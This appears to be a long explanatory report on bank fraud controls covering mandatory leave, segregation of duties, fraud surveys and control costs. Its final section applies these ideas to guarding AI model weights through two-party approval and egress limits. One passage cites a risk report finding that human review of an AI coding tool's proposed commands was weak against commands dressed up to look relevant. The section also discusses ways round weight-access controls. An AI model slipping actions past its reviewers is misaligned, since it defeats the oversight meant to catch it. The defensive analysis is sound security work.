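| CEBS guidelines, 2010 | Two consecutive weeks, or a desk holiday | Front-office staff | National supervisors comply or explain |
| Basel principles, 2021 | Two consecutive weeks | Officers and employees | International standard |
| MaRisk, 2024 version | Ten consecutive trading days with positions handed over | Traders in Germany | Circular interpreting a statute |
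| Reserve Bank of India | Ten working days, unannounced | Sensitive posts on a list the board approves | Binding direction |

The agreement on about two weeks is weak evidence that two weeks is the right length. FINRA noted that the practice was already common in banking, so supervisors may have copied a familiar figure from one another without testing it separately. The rules differ much more on who must take leave and whether the bank can refuse.

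How a bank counts the days also matters. One banker asked BankersOnline whether public holidays could count towards an internal rule requiring 40 consecutive hours away. BankersOnline replied that an employee who took the leave next to a holiday weekend might then miss two working days at most. Counting in trading or working days, as FINRA, Germany and India do, prevents this.

### What examiners check

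An examiner can begin with the organisation chart, the list of users and their permissions, the leave policy and the exceptions to it. These documents only describe how the bank is supposed to work. To find out whether it works that way, the examiner has to compare them with records of who released payments, who logged in during their leave and who holds the keys.

A model examination report from the FDIC describes a fictional bank that kept bearer bonds, which belong to whoever holds them, in a vault drawer with two locks. Tellers could easily reach both keys, so any one of them could have opened the drawer alone. Someone who checked only that the drawer had two locks would have recorded it as under dual control. The bank's outside accountants had already pointed out the problem with the keys. The report also lists the bank's vacation policy as an internal control weakness.

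Examiners find it harder to check whether people feel free to use their powers. Heartland's dual controls, for example, passed one examination after another. FINRA suggests more revealing questions, such as whether employees are encouraged to challenge a trader's inadequate answer. An examiner could test the firm's reply by asking for the last few times an employee did so.

### What happens when a bank fails

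In the US, examiners raise most problems privately with the bank before any penalty. They write up the problem, and the board has to respond. The FDIC's *Basic Examination Concepts and Guidelines* (2025) sets out the system examiners use to rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5, overall and on components including management. Poor controls can worsen the management rating, which can lead to more frequent examinations and make it harder to get permission to expand.

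If the bank does not fix the problem, or the problem is serious, the supervisor can formally order it to stop an unsafe practice, fine it, and remove individuals or ban them from banking. In an extreme case, US regulators forced Daiwa to leave the country.

EU supervisors make a similar judgement through the supervisory review and evaluation process, in which they assess each bank's risks and controls. They can then order improvements or require the bank to hold more capital. The EBA published revised guidelines for this process in June 2026, but they apply only from January 2027, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA updates SREP guidelines* (2026). The older version applies until then.

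Fines after a rogue-trading loss tend to be much smaller than the loss. France's banking commission fined Société Générale €4 million in 2008, less than a thousandth of what the bank had lost on Kerviel's trades, and the British penalties on UBS and Macquarie were also well below the trading losses. A fine adds little to the motivation of a bank that has just lost billions. It probably has more influence on other banks, and on managers who fear for their own careers. Penalties for weak controls that had not yet led to a loss would have more influence still, but they are much harder to justify because the bank can argue that nothing went wrong.

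### Why supervisors leave the design to banks

Supervisors mostly specify what controls should achieve and let the bank decide how, partly because banks differ. A rule that requires four people to handle every payment would be reasonable at Citibank but impossible at a rural bank with a dozen employees. Trading also changes quickly, so a list of products and required checks would soon be out of date. CEBS gave this reason for refusing to define market-related activities in detail.

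Responsibility is another reason for supervisors not to design a bank's controls themselves. Under the Federal Reserve's *Commercial Bank Examination Manual*, directors can delegate the daily running of a bank but not their responsibility for the consequences of unsound policies. If a supervisor designed the controls, a bank that followed the design and still lost money could reasonably blame the supervisor. The bank would also have less reason to look for weaknesses the design had missed.

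The drawback is that a bank may learn that its controls were inadequate only after a loss, when the supervisor judges them in hindsight. Managers can also persuade themselves that their own arrangements are good enough. Experience in India before 2015 and in London before 2008 suggests that many banks will not enforce unpopular leave rules just because a supervisor encourages them to.

A fixed requirement is most useful where an outsider can easily check compliance and much the same requirement suits every bank. A rule requiring ten days without access meets both conditions fairly well, and examiners can check it against login records. They can also easily check Germany's rule on separating trading from its checkers at board level by looking at the organisation chart. How thoroughly a clerk should question a trader depends on the trade, so a fixed rule would be either too weak for large cases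 or too burdensome for small ones. The depth of questioning has to remain a matter of judgement, and this was where the controls failed at Société Générale.

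## What fraud data show about effectiveness

The famous cases show how frauds got past banks' controls, but not how many frauds the controls prevented. Measuring that would require data on many organizations, including some that had no fraud.

### The 2026 survey of fraud examiners

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys certified examiners about frauds that people commit against their own employers. For ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), each examiner described the largest such case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them.

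The examiners also reported which of 18 controls each organization had at the time of the fraud. Job rotation and mandatory leave, which the survey counts as a single control, were in place in 27 percent of cases. The median loss was $65,000 in those cases and $128,000 in the others, and the median duration was 8 months compared with 12.

Ending a fraud sooner would explain part of the difference in losses. If money disappeared at a steady rate, stopping a $128,000 fraud after 8 months instead of 12 would reduce the loss to about $85,000. The rest of the difference may arise because thieves take more in later months as they grow confident, or because organizations with leave policies differ in other ways. The figures also can't show whether rotation or leave matters more, or whether the leave met the Federal Reserve's conditions.

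Frauds by three or more people had a median loss of $324,000, compared with $55,000 for one person acting alone. Parking Today's *Fighting Fraud* gives similar figures from an earlier survey, $329,000 and $75,000. ACFE suggests that groups can get around controls more easily. Larger schemes may also need more people. Almost half of the 2026 cases involved more than one person, so collusion is evidently not rare. But many accomplices were suppliers or customers, who could not have acted as second approvers inside the organization.

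Examiners named an override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19 percent of cases, and a lack of controls in 33 percent. The share for overrides was about the same for junior employees and executives, so the category probably includes more than senior managers abusing their authority.

Banking and financial services accounted for 439 of the cases, more than any other industry. These cases had a median loss of $100,000 and a median duration of 8 months. Executives committed only 9 percent of these frauds but caused a median loss of $1.4 million, compared with $64,000 for ordinary employees. Most of these cases are therefore much smaller than the trading scandals. ACFE also defines occupational fraud as misusing an employer's resources for personal enrichment, which does not quite describe a trader who hides losses to keep his job.

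Among victim organizations with fewer than 100 employees, 8 percent used job rotation or mandatory leave, compared with 32 percent of larger ones. A small organization often has nobody to take over an absent employee's work.

### Why the survey can't isolate one control

All 18 controls were associated with lower median losses, including some that seem unlikely to have much effect:

| Control | Share of cases | Median loss with and without it | Median duration with and without it |
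|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 71% | $84,000 / $186,000 | 10 / 18 months |
| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 / $200,000 | 12 / 18 months |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 / $149,000 | 8 / 16 months |
| Job rotation or mandatory leave | 27% | $65,000 / $128,000 | 8 / 12 months |
| Employee support programmes | 63% | $80,000 / $125,000 | 12 / 12 months |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | 14% | $100,000 / $108,000 | 8 / 12 months |

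A code of conduct is associated with as large a reduction in losses as job rotation and mandatory leave. A code alone is unlikely to halve losses. Organizations that have one probably also tend to have auditors, attentive managers and decent accounting systems, so the reduction associated with each control partly reflects the effects of the others.

The average reduction across the 18 controls was 37 percent. If each control had that effect independently, adopting all 18 would reduce a $200,000 fraud to about $50. The effects must therefore overlap a great deal, and ACFE's simple comparisons don't separate them.

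Industry may also explain some of the difference. The median fraud in banking lasted 8 months, the same as in organizations with rotation or mandatory leave. If banks use mandatory leave more than other organizations, part of its apparent effect on duration could come from other features of banking, such as daily reconciliation. Industry is less likely to explain the gap in losses, because the median loss in banking was close to the median for all cases.

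The survey covers only frauds that someone discovered and an examiner chose to report. It doesn't count organizations without fraud, so it can't show whether any control makes fraud less common. An effective control can even raise the median loss among discovered frauds.

Suppose 100 organizations have one fraud each, and 60 of the frauds cost $20,000 while 40 cost $150,000. Without mandatory leave, the organizations discover only the large frauds, so the median reported loss is $150,000. With leave, they discover all 100, and the median falls to $20,000 even if leave did not reduce the loss from any fraud. Leave has helped by exposing 60 more thieves, but the fall in the median greatly exaggerates the money saved.

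Suppose instead that the organizations would discover every fraud, and that mandatory leave deters the 60 small ones. The median loss rises from $20,000 to $150,000, so a survey of the remaining cases would make leave look harmful even though it prevented most of the frauds.

The survey's figures on fraudsters who refused to take holidays have a similar weakness. Their frauds had a median duration of at least 18 months, compared with 12 months for all cases. Staying at work may have helped them hide the fraud for longer, but a longer fraud also gives colleagues more time to notice that someone never takes a holiday.

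Segregation of duties is not among the 18 controls. ACFE includes it in a checklist for preventing fraud but did not ask in the survey whether the victims had it. Some of the cases that examiners attributed to a lack of controls presumably involved one person with incompatible duties, as at Barings, but the published figures do not show how many.

### Weaknesses disclosed before the fraud came out

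Hindsight may bias investigators who are asked about controls after a fraud, because almost any fraud looks like proof of a weak control. Studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act can avoid this bias by using auditors' yearly opinions to identify companies that had a material weakness on record before anyone knew about a fraud.

*Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2015) compares auditors' opinions from 2004 to 2007 with frauds revealed between 2005 and 2010. It counts cases where top managers allegedly falsified the accounts and the result was government enforcement or a settled shareholder lawsuit. Such a fraud later came to light at 2.49 percent of companies with a material weakness in internal control, compared with 0.92 percent of similar companies without one.

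That is a large relative difference, but more than 97 percent of the companies with a weakness had no revealed fraud. Auditors had reported a material weakness before only 36 of the 127 frauds in the research (American Accounting Association, 2017).

Donelson and colleagues tested several explanations for the link between weak controls and fraud. Weak controls predicted frauds already under way while the weakness existed, but not frauds that began later. This suggests that the weakness provided an opportunity for fraud, because if it were just a sign of dishonest managers, it should also have predicted the later frauds.

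The link between material weaknesses and fraud could also arise because disclosing a weakness prompts lawyers and regulators to investigate, so they find more fraud even if no more occurs. The link remained after the researchers excluded cases in which the legal complaint mentioned the disclosure. Companies with material weaknesses also scored worse on a measure that does not depend on anyone discovering a fraud, based on warning signs in the accounts such as unusual sales growth.

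The link came entirely from weaknesses affecting the whole company, such as an ineffective internal audit department. Weaknesses in a single process did not predict fraud, and only five frauds occurred in an area where the auditors had identified a specific weakness. However, the study concerned top managers, who can often order a subordinate to make an entry. It therefore provides little evidence about segregation of duties as banks mostly apply it, process by process, such as whether an independent back office stops a trader. The findings are consistent with the Heartland case, where a second approver was of little use against the chief executive.

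Auditors' opinions are an imperfect measure of controls. Calvin (2017) cites earlier research suggesting that auditors miss most material weaknesses. If auditors miss weaknesses at random, some companies rated sound have weak controls, and the true difference in fraud is larger than measured. If auditors look harder at companies they already distrust, the measured difference could be too large.

### What banks' loss records add

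Banks also keep records of operational losses, which include fraud, processing mistakes, system failures and fines for mistreating customers. Many share them anonymously through ORX, an industry association. *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 700,000 losses of at least €20,000 at 74 large banks between 2002 and 2017.

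Banks took an average of 251 days to discover a loss after it occurred, and internal fraud tended to take longer than most other types. A fraud that began last year may still be hidden, so counting frauds by the year they began understates the number in recent years.

ORX's *Gross op risk losses fall despite geopolitical and regulatory uncertainty* puts member banks' total operational risk losses at €13.8 billion in 2024, down from an average of €23.8 billion over the previous five years. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026) reports another low in 2025. But ORX attributes the 2024 fall largely to fewer losses from misconduct towards clients and from failed transactions, so the fall is not evidence that banks have become better at stopping dishonest employees.

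Insiders account for a small part of banks' fraud losses, about 10 percent at large US bank holding companies. A change in that share, or in internal fraud's share of all operational losses, would be hard to interpret. Suppose that internal fraud costs a group of banks €1 billion every year while their total operational losses rise from €10 billion to €20 billion because of fines for mis-selling. Internal fraud's share halves, although employees steal as much as before. Something like this may well have happened after the 2008 financial crisis, when losses from improper business practices surged, according to Aldasoro and colleagues.

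Comparing banks is also difficult. Aldasoro and colleagues found lower operational losses where regulation and supervision were better, but they used a broad index of financial reform that does not measure block leave or dual control. *Haste Makes Waste* found that US bank holding companies that grew faster had significantly higher operational losses. Curti, Fauver and Mihov (2023), in *Workforce Policies and Operational Risk*, found lower losses at holding companies that treated their workers better. A slow-growing bank with contented staff might also enforce its leave policy more strictly, and a study that did not account for growth and staff treatment would attribute the whole difference in losses to the policy.

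### Why the big trading losses settle little

Société Générale and UBS lost billions to rogue traders, while Macquarie's more recent loss was far smaller. Large rogue-trading losses are too rare for this difference to show a trend towards smaller losses.

If losses above $1 billion occurred independently, once every five years on average, the chance of a decade without one would be 14 percent. Better controls that halved the rate would raise that chance to 37 percent. A decade without such a loss would therefore be only 2.7 times as likely if the controls halved the rate as if they had no effect, so someone who had doubted them should still have considerable doubt.

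The size of each loss also depends on the market. If Société Générale had caught Kerviel at the end of 2007, when he was hiding a profit, it would have had no trading loss, even though its controls had failed just as badly. Three weeks later, the same failure cost it billions. Loss data therefore exclude unauthorised trading that happens to make money, even though it is just as risky.

Banks could also have fewer rogue-trading losses because they trade less with their own money, or because software now confirms trades faster. A decline for either reason would be little evidence of whether separate front and back offices or mandatory leave work.

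Continuing losses don't prove that the controls are useless either. ORX (2026) reports that the Indian bank IDFC First Bank paid $64.3 million in February 2026 over an alleged employee fraud. We can't judge a bank's controls from such cases without knowing how many other frauds they prevented, and nobody records the employees who considered fraud and decided against it.

### A study that could measure prevention

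Existing experiments on second approvers and the Argentine study of loan officers measure how people behave under particular controls but don't count frauds. To measure a control's effect on fraud, researchers would need to assign the control at random, include people who never commit fraud, and search equally hard for fraud with and without the control.

A group of banks could run such a study with mandatory leave. They would choose posts that current rules don't cover and randomly select half of them. Staff in those posts would take two weeks of leave a year, with no remote access and a replacement doing their work. Staff in the other posts would start several years later. Assigning whole teams together would be best, because a trader whose neighbour goes on leave may become more careful too.

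Independent auditors would then examine both groups with equal care, without knowing which posts had mandatory leave. They would record when each fraud began, when the bank discovered it and how much it cost. If fewer frauds began in the group with leave, that would be evidence that leave deters fraud. If the number was the same but the frauds ended sooner, leave would be working by helping the bank detect them.

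The study would have to be large. Suppose that a new fraud begins in one post in 1,000 each year, and that mandatory leave halves the rate. The banks would need about 47,000 years of work in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. They could then expect about 47 frauds without leave and 24 with it. A five-year study would need roughly 19,000 posts across both groups, or about 240 at each of the 79 banks in ORX's 2026 summary. It would need more if the banks assigned whole teams to each group instead of individual posts.

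A study of mandatory leave should use the number of frauds as its main outcome rather than the money lost, because a few enormous cases dominate the losses. In ACFE's survey, the average loss was 14 times the median. A single case like Jérôme Kerviel's at Société Générale in the group with mandatory leave could make the policy look disastrous.

No supervisor would let a bank combine its trading desk and back office as an experiment, so segregation of duties has to be tested in other ways. Banks could compare stronger and weaker versions, for example by requiring evidence from outside the bank before staff close an alert at randomly chosen desks. Supervisors could also study changes in the rules. When India made surprise leave compulsory in 2021, some banks presumably had to change more than others. Supervisors could use confidential loss records from before and after the change to check whether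 losses fell more at those banks, though this comparison would be less reliable than a randomized one.

A cheaper test would be to plant false trades, with safeguards to prevent real losses, and count how many the staff catch. The tester should act like a rogue trader, offering plausible explanations and cancelling a trade when someone asks about it. This would directly measure the weakness that Kerviel exploited, and a bank could repeat it often enough to get a useful estimate of the detection rate. It would not measure deterrence, because the testers have no reason to fear being caught.

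## What the controls cost

Internal controls require a bank to employ more people, find cover for staff on leave, and pay for software and audits. Each transaction takes longer, and the bank loses some specialist knowledge when people change posts. If nobody really performs a check, the bank relies on protection it does not have.

Segregation of duties costs the most relative to the amount of work in a small office. A large trading floor needs dozens of settlement staff anyway, so keeping their duties separate from the traders' adds little to the wage bill. An office with one trader and half a day's settlement work has to hire a second person or send the settlement work elsewhere.

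Two weeks of block leave is ten working days out of about 250, or 4 percent of the working year. If absences never overlapped, one replacement could cover 25 posts, but few people could learn 25 specialised jobs. Banks owe most employees a holiday anyway, so the extra cost comes mainly from training replacements and from slower work while they fill in.

### Checking 2,000 payments a day

Suppose a team releases 2,000 payments a day under dual control, and a second employee spends two minutes checking each one. The checks take 4,000 minutes, or about 67 staff-hours, a day. If each checker works seven and a half hours a day, the bank needs nine of them. At an assumed $40 an hour and 250 working days a year, the checks cost about $667,000 a year, or $1.33 per payment.

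Customers also have to wait, because payments don't arrive evenly. Nine people can check 270 payments an hour. If 1,000 payments arrive in the last two hours before the payment system closes, the team can check only 540 of them, so the other 460 miss the deadline. The bank would need 17 checkers for those two hours to release them all.

A value threshold reduces the work of dual control by letting one person release small payments alone. Suppose a bank sends 2,000 payments a day, of which 1,800 are below $50,000 and average $5,000, while the other 200 average $500,000. Requiring a second check only on the large ones saves 60 staff-hours a day, or $600,000 a year, and still covers $100 million of the $109 million sent each day.

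The other $9 million goes out on one person's approval. A threshold limits the size of each theft but not the total, because a dishonest employee who knows the threshold can keep every payment just below it. One false payment of $49,000 each working day comes to $12.25 million a year.

Banks partly solve this problem in lending. According to the Federal Reserve's *Management Activities and Internal Controls* (2021), most banks with a loan committee have it review every new loan, the largest before the bank pays out and the rest before or after. The threshold for advance review can depend on the borrower's total debt instead of the size of the loan, so a borrower can't avoid it by taking several small loans. A payments team could similarly apply its threshold to the total it sends to one account over a month.

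A thief could get around that limit by using several accounts, so the bank should also check the first payment to any new account and any change to an existing account number. If 5 percent of the small payments fall into this group, staff would have to make 90 more checks a day, which would take three hours. Checking a random 5 percent of all small payments would take up to another three hours.

| Rule | Second checks per day | Staff-hours per day | Cost per year | Sent daily on one approval |
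|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every payment | 2,000 | 67 | $667,000 | Nothing |
| Check payments of $50,000 or more | 200 | 7 | $67,000 | $9 million |
| Also check new accounts and a random 5 percent | Up to 380 | 13 | $127,000 | About $8 million |

The random sample detects fraud slowly. If a thief gets past the other checks and sends one false payment a day, the sample has a 36 percent chance of missing all of the first 20 and a 5 percent chance of missing all of the first 60. On average 19 payments, worth about $930,000, would go out before the sample included one. If the checkers recognise only 60 percent of the false payments they look at, the average rises to 32 payments and nearly $1.6 million.

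Checking all the small payments below the threshold costs an extra $600,000 a year, so it pays for itself only if it prevents at least that much in losses, such as 12 thefts of $50,000. Honest mistakes add less to these losses if customers report them promptly and the bank can recover the money.

### Software and audits

The best public figures on audit costs concern section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires larger listed companies to get an auditor's opinion on their financial controls. In *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined 98 companies that lost their exemption from this requirement between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year they lost it. After adjusting for revenue, GAO found that companies without the exemption paid 19 percent more in audit fees than exempt ones. The sample was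 too small to represent all US companies.

Companies also pay for staff and software to document and test their controls. GAO cites a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, in which these internal costs averaged about $700,000 at companies with one location and $1.6 million at those with ten or more. They averaged $1 million to $1.3 million at companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion, and about $1.8 million at larger ones.

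Larger companies spend more in total but much less in proportion to their size. For a company with $1 billion in revenue, spending $1 million on section 404 takes 0.1 percent of revenue. That is about 11 times the share for a company with $20 billion in revenue that spends $1.8 million.

People were already complaining about the burden on small companies soon after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* cites an earlier GAO study that put median audit fees at $1.14 per $100 of revenue for companies with a market value of $75 million or less, and 13 cents for companies worth more than $1 billion.

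Costs also vary widely among small companies. The Journal of Accountancy reported that the consulting firm Lord & Benoit put the average total cost for smaller public companies at $78,457. The firm's estimates ranged from $23,000 for a small software company to $197,000 for a manufacturer with many locations. In a survey by the SEC, the US securities regulator, companies expected to spend a mean of $1.2 million on internal controls the following year, according to CFO magazine.

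Congress exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares from the auditor's opinion in 2010. The SEC then studied whether to extend relief to those with up to $250 million. Claims Journal (2011) reported that the SEC's staff found no specific evidence that the savings would justify the loss of investor protection.

These figures show how costs change with size, but they are a poor guide to the cost of segregation of duties. They cover every control over financial reporting, and GAO notes that companies can't easily separate the internal costs from other spending. They also omit most of the cost of checking payments and covering for staff on leave.

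### What Société Générale and UBS spent

Société Générale's estimate of the cost of repairing its controls rose quickly. *SG moves on from Kerviel* reports that in early 2008 Jean-Pierre Mustier, the head of its investment bank, thought better systems and processes could cost up to €50 million. The bank soon planned to invest more than €100 million over two years, according to *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*. Société Générale's *Plans d’action et contrôles supplémentaires engagés depuis le début de l'année 2008* (2012) gives a total of €180 million between 2008 and 2011. The three figures may not cover exactly the same work.

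The bank spent €74 million of this on computer security for about 180 sensitive applications. It also trained 8,200 employees on fraud risk and set up a group to calculate trading results independently. More than 200 employees worked on the programme or its follow-up.

The €180 million was less than 4 percent of what Société Générale lost on Kerviel's trades. Spread over four years, it comes to €45 million a year. At that rate, the spending would pay for itself if it prevented one €4.9 billion loss every 109 years. This comparison somewhat understates the cost of the controls, because it leaves out the traders' lost time and any running costs that the bank did not count as investment.

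UBS had spent about £16 million on the independent investigation into Adoboli's trading by the time the FSA fined it £29.7 million. The two sums came to about 3 percent of the $2.3 billion loss. The FSA also credited the bank's new managers with committing significant resources to fixing the problems, but did not publish an amount.

Switzerland's regulator added to UBS's costs. FINMA (2012) concluded that UBS would have detected the fraud sooner with better controls, and appointed an independent third party to make sure the bank fixed them. UBS might also have to hold more capital against operational risk, according to Financial Planning's *UBS Fined $47.6 Million, Faces Higher Capital Level on Loss*. Holding more capital can cost more than fixing the controls. If a bank had to replace $1 billion of debt with shareholders' money, and shareholders expected a return five percentage points higher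 than lenders did, the extra cost would be $50 million a year.

### Paying for a check nobody performs

A neglected check can be worse than none, because it may lead managers to skip another precaution. In June 2010, UBS's internal auditors found that desk supervisors did not always receive the reports they needed. The auditors rated this a medium risk, so they could close the issue by looking at evidence of a fix without testing it, and they later did. In December 2010, UBS cited a recent audit as its reason for not reviewing controls in Adoboli's business. In 2011, the report on his cancelled and late fund trades went to the wrong supervisor.

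UBS had also paid for a monitoring system that let operations staff flag suspicious items for a supervisor. The system generated many alerts, but the FSA found that staff apparently never used the flagging feature.

Outside auditors can also wrongly reassure people about a company's controls. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct their accounts. In 66 percent of cases, the auditors had given a favourable opinion on the controls and changed it only after the problem became public.

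A bank can sometimes tell from its staffing that a check is being neglected. In the payments example, if the bank assigned one person to check all 2,000 payments, the log would still have two names for each payment. But that person would have an average of 13.5 seconds per payment, hardly enough to find the customer's instruction.

### Banks with too few people

A bank with three people in operations can't give four functions to four people, and separating duties is even harder when one of them is away. Small organizations in general use rotation and mandatory leave much less often than large ones. Supervisors allow for this by accepting compensating controls. The FDIC expects a bank without a two-week leave policy to have and strictly enforce such controls, and serious weaknesses can count against the bank's management rating. The Federal Reserve suggests continuous rotation for small banks,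 to avoid an "undue burden".

| Compensating control | What it replaces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An owner or outside director reviews transactions | A second approver or reconciler | The reviewer may be the thief, or may see only what the employee hands over. |
| Someone counts the cash without warning | Separation of custody from records | It covers only what people can count, and fails if the date leaks. |
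| An outside accountant reconciles the accounts | An independent back office | A monthly visit comes too late to stop a wire transfer. |
| The employee takes one week of leave and spends a second on other work | Two weeks of block leave | The employee may still be nearby to explain away a strange entry. |

Surprise counts of tellers' cash drawers are cheap, and the FDIC considers them a fundamental control. It also wants each teller to have a separate drawer so that a shortage can be traced to one person. If directors lack the expertise to examine a bank's accounts themselves, the Federal Reserve encourages them to hire a qualified accountant. The accountant should get statements directly from the other banks that hold the bank's money, since an employee who passes them on could alter them first.

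Mandatory leave causes more resentment. In *Two-week vacation requirement*, an online discussion among bankers that began in 2008, an employee of a small community bank complained that the rule tied up half of people's holidays, while local competitors required only one week. The rule also seemed to increase staff turnover. Another participant thought the only easy solution was to give everyone an extra week off, which would cost about 2 percent of a year's pay.

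Splitting the two weeks is cheaper. In *Two Weeks Vacation Rules* (2003), another discussion on the same site, a banker passed on a consultant's suggestion that employees take one week of holiday, then spend a week training or working in an unrelated part of the bank. The second week helps only if the employee loses access to the usual systems. When someone in the later discussion suggested having the employee sort mail, another banker replied that the mail-room staff at his bank also processed deposits and loan payments.

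A bank can also limit the full two weeks to its riskiest posts. One participant described a bank that reduced the requirement to five days for everyone except staff who handled cash. Another analysed each post at her bank, including who covered for it, which systems it gave access to and what other controls applied. Her board then approved five working days without remote access, and she said the Federal Reserve was fine with that. These accounts are anonymous and show only what some bankers believe examiners accept, not a general rule.

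A single absence can expose theft if the replacement really does the work. The Oklahoma Bankers Association (2021) describes an experienced employee at a small bank who handled dealer payments and the large suspense accounts that went with them. Colleagues accepted her explanations because auditing the accounts was so tedious. During one of her rare holidays, her replacement found well over $100,000 that nobody could reconcile, and her theft was discovered.

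### Are the costs proportionate?

The main argument for expensive controls is that a single loss can end a bank. When the FSA fined UBS, the regulator's head of enforcement warned that failures to manage risk "can cause firms to fail" (Channel 4 News, 2012). Barings did fail, but Société Générale survived a far larger loss because it was a far larger bank. It still reported a net profit of €947 million for 2007, 82 percent less than the year before (Expatica, 2008).

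Critics can reply that most frauds are small and that cheaper monitoring might catch them. Software can examine every payment at almost no extra cost and pass only the unusual ones to a person. If it flagged 1 percent of the 1,800 small payments in the example, investigating them at ten minutes each would take three hours a day. The FDIC generally considers well-designed automated controls superior to manual ones. For instance, software can lock a dormant account until a second employee approves a withdrawal, and send a report of each approval to someone who wasn't involved.

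Société Générale's reforms included monitoring of this kind. A central team now receives alerts from across the investment bank and investigates when many concern the same activity. This would have helped against Kerviel, because the 39 alerts about him were spread over several departments. It also costs much less than having a second person check every trade.

Most frauds are small, but a few enormous cases dominated the losses in the 2026 survey of fraud examiners. Monitoring that catches many small thefts may therefore stop a larger share of frauds than of losses.

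The balance can be different at an individual bank. Suppose a small bank with $10 million in capital expects two $20,000 frauds a year and has a 1 in 500 chance each year of losing all its capital to a large one. The small frauds cost it an average of $40,000 a year and the large one $20,000. A control that cost $30,000 a year and halved the chance of the large loss would save an average of $10,000 a year, so an owner who considered only average losses would not buy it.

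The bank's failure would also hurt others who had no say in that decision, including its employees, its borrowers and the deposit insurer. Supervisors therefore have good reason to require more protection against ruinous losses than owners would choose. But that reason justifies an expensive control only where one person could otherwise cause such a loss. A second approver for a $5 million wire easily meets that test, but one for a $500 payment does not if the bank limits how many such payments one employee can send.

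## How AI developers restrict access to model weights

Most of the bank frauds left a gap somewhere in the accounts, even if nobody looked for it. Someone who steals model weights only copies a file, so the developer still has the original. The developer can't recall the copy, switch it off or see what the thief does with it.

Most customers use a model without holding its weights. They send requests to the developer's computers, which run the model and return an answer. The developer can filter and log those requests and cut off anyone who misuses the service. A thief with the weights can run the model on other computers without these safeguards. This is the main concern in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

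In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the key worked for models including Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors never reached the weights. If they had copied them, cancelling the key would not have stopped them from using the model.

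### Who needs to touch the file

Several groups work with model weights or the machines that hold them. Training staff run the programs that create the weights and save copies during training. Inference staff, who run the finished model for customers, load copies onto many machines, often in several data centres. Evaluation staff test what the model can do. Infrastructure staff manage the storage, networks and the list of who may use them. If the developer rents its computers, the cloud provider's employees maintain the hardware.

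Few of these people need to copy the file. An evaluator can usually send questions and read the answers, just as a customer does. An inference engineer needs a program to load the weights but seldom needs to open them. This work is well suited to Clark and Wilson's rule for business software, that staff should change data only through approved programs. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to give researchers tools that work without direct access to weights (Anthropic, 2026).

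Infrastructure staff are the hardest to restrict because those who control permissions, like the administrator of a bank's wire system, may be able to grant themselves access.

### Anthropic's two-party rule

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) proposed that AI developers adopt multi-party authorization, under which two or more named people must approve a request before a system grants access or carries out an action. It cited as precedents the two keys of a secure vault and the financial controls required by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Nobody would have permanent access to critical systems. Employees would ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. Anthropic wanted this for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy the most advanced models, and thought that even small AI companies could implement it.

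In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had applied a version of the rule to model weights, as one of more than 100 security controls. The controls were part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic applied the protections to its new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, without having established that the model was that capable.

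An Anthropic employee who needs access to model weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic expects this to reduce the chance that a single compromised account exposes the weights. It should also make monitoring easier, because security staff have fewer open permissions to watch.

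The physical key makes a remote theft with stolen logins, like the one at Bangladesh Bank, much harder. How well the approval rule protects against a dishonest employee depends on the approver. Anthropic describes the approval as peer review, which leaves unclear whether the approver can be a close teammate and whether anyone checks what the requester does once access is granted.

Approvers may also stop paying attention. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report described how employees review commands proposed by its coding tool. The review appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because nearly every command employees saw was harmless. Requests for weights are presumably rarer and more serious, so people may read them more carefully, but an approver who has seen 200 legitimate requests and no bad ones has much the same reason to relax.

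An engineer could also get round the rule by changing the software that handles the weights so that it sends a copy elsewhere. Anthropic therefore requires extra reviews for some changes to the code repositories that hold weights and security systems, and engineers must sign their changes cryptographically. Other controls limit what a thief can do with a stolen login. Systems containing weights accept only approved company devices, users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and sensitive resources reject requests from unapproved network locations.

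Anthropic's 2024 plans also included fake model weights as bait. Employees open the real weights for legitimate work but have no honest reason to open the fake ones, so an alert about the fake weights is much stronger evidence of wrongdoing than an alert about the real ones.

### How egress limits work

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected environment in a given time. It works for weights because they are large, several terabytes for Anthropic's models, while the answers a model sends to customers are small. The time needed to copy the weights is their size divided by the speed at which data can leave. For a model of two terabytes:

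| Outgoing limit | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

Suppose a service sends a million answers an hour, each of 4,000 bytes. That takes about 8.9 megabits per second, so the developer could limit outgoing data to 10 megabits per second. A thief using only the spare capacity would need about five and a half months to copy two terabytes. If the service were idle half the time and the limit stayed the same, the thief could also use the idle capacity and finish in about 33 days. Lowering the limit when customers are asleep would remove that extra capacity.

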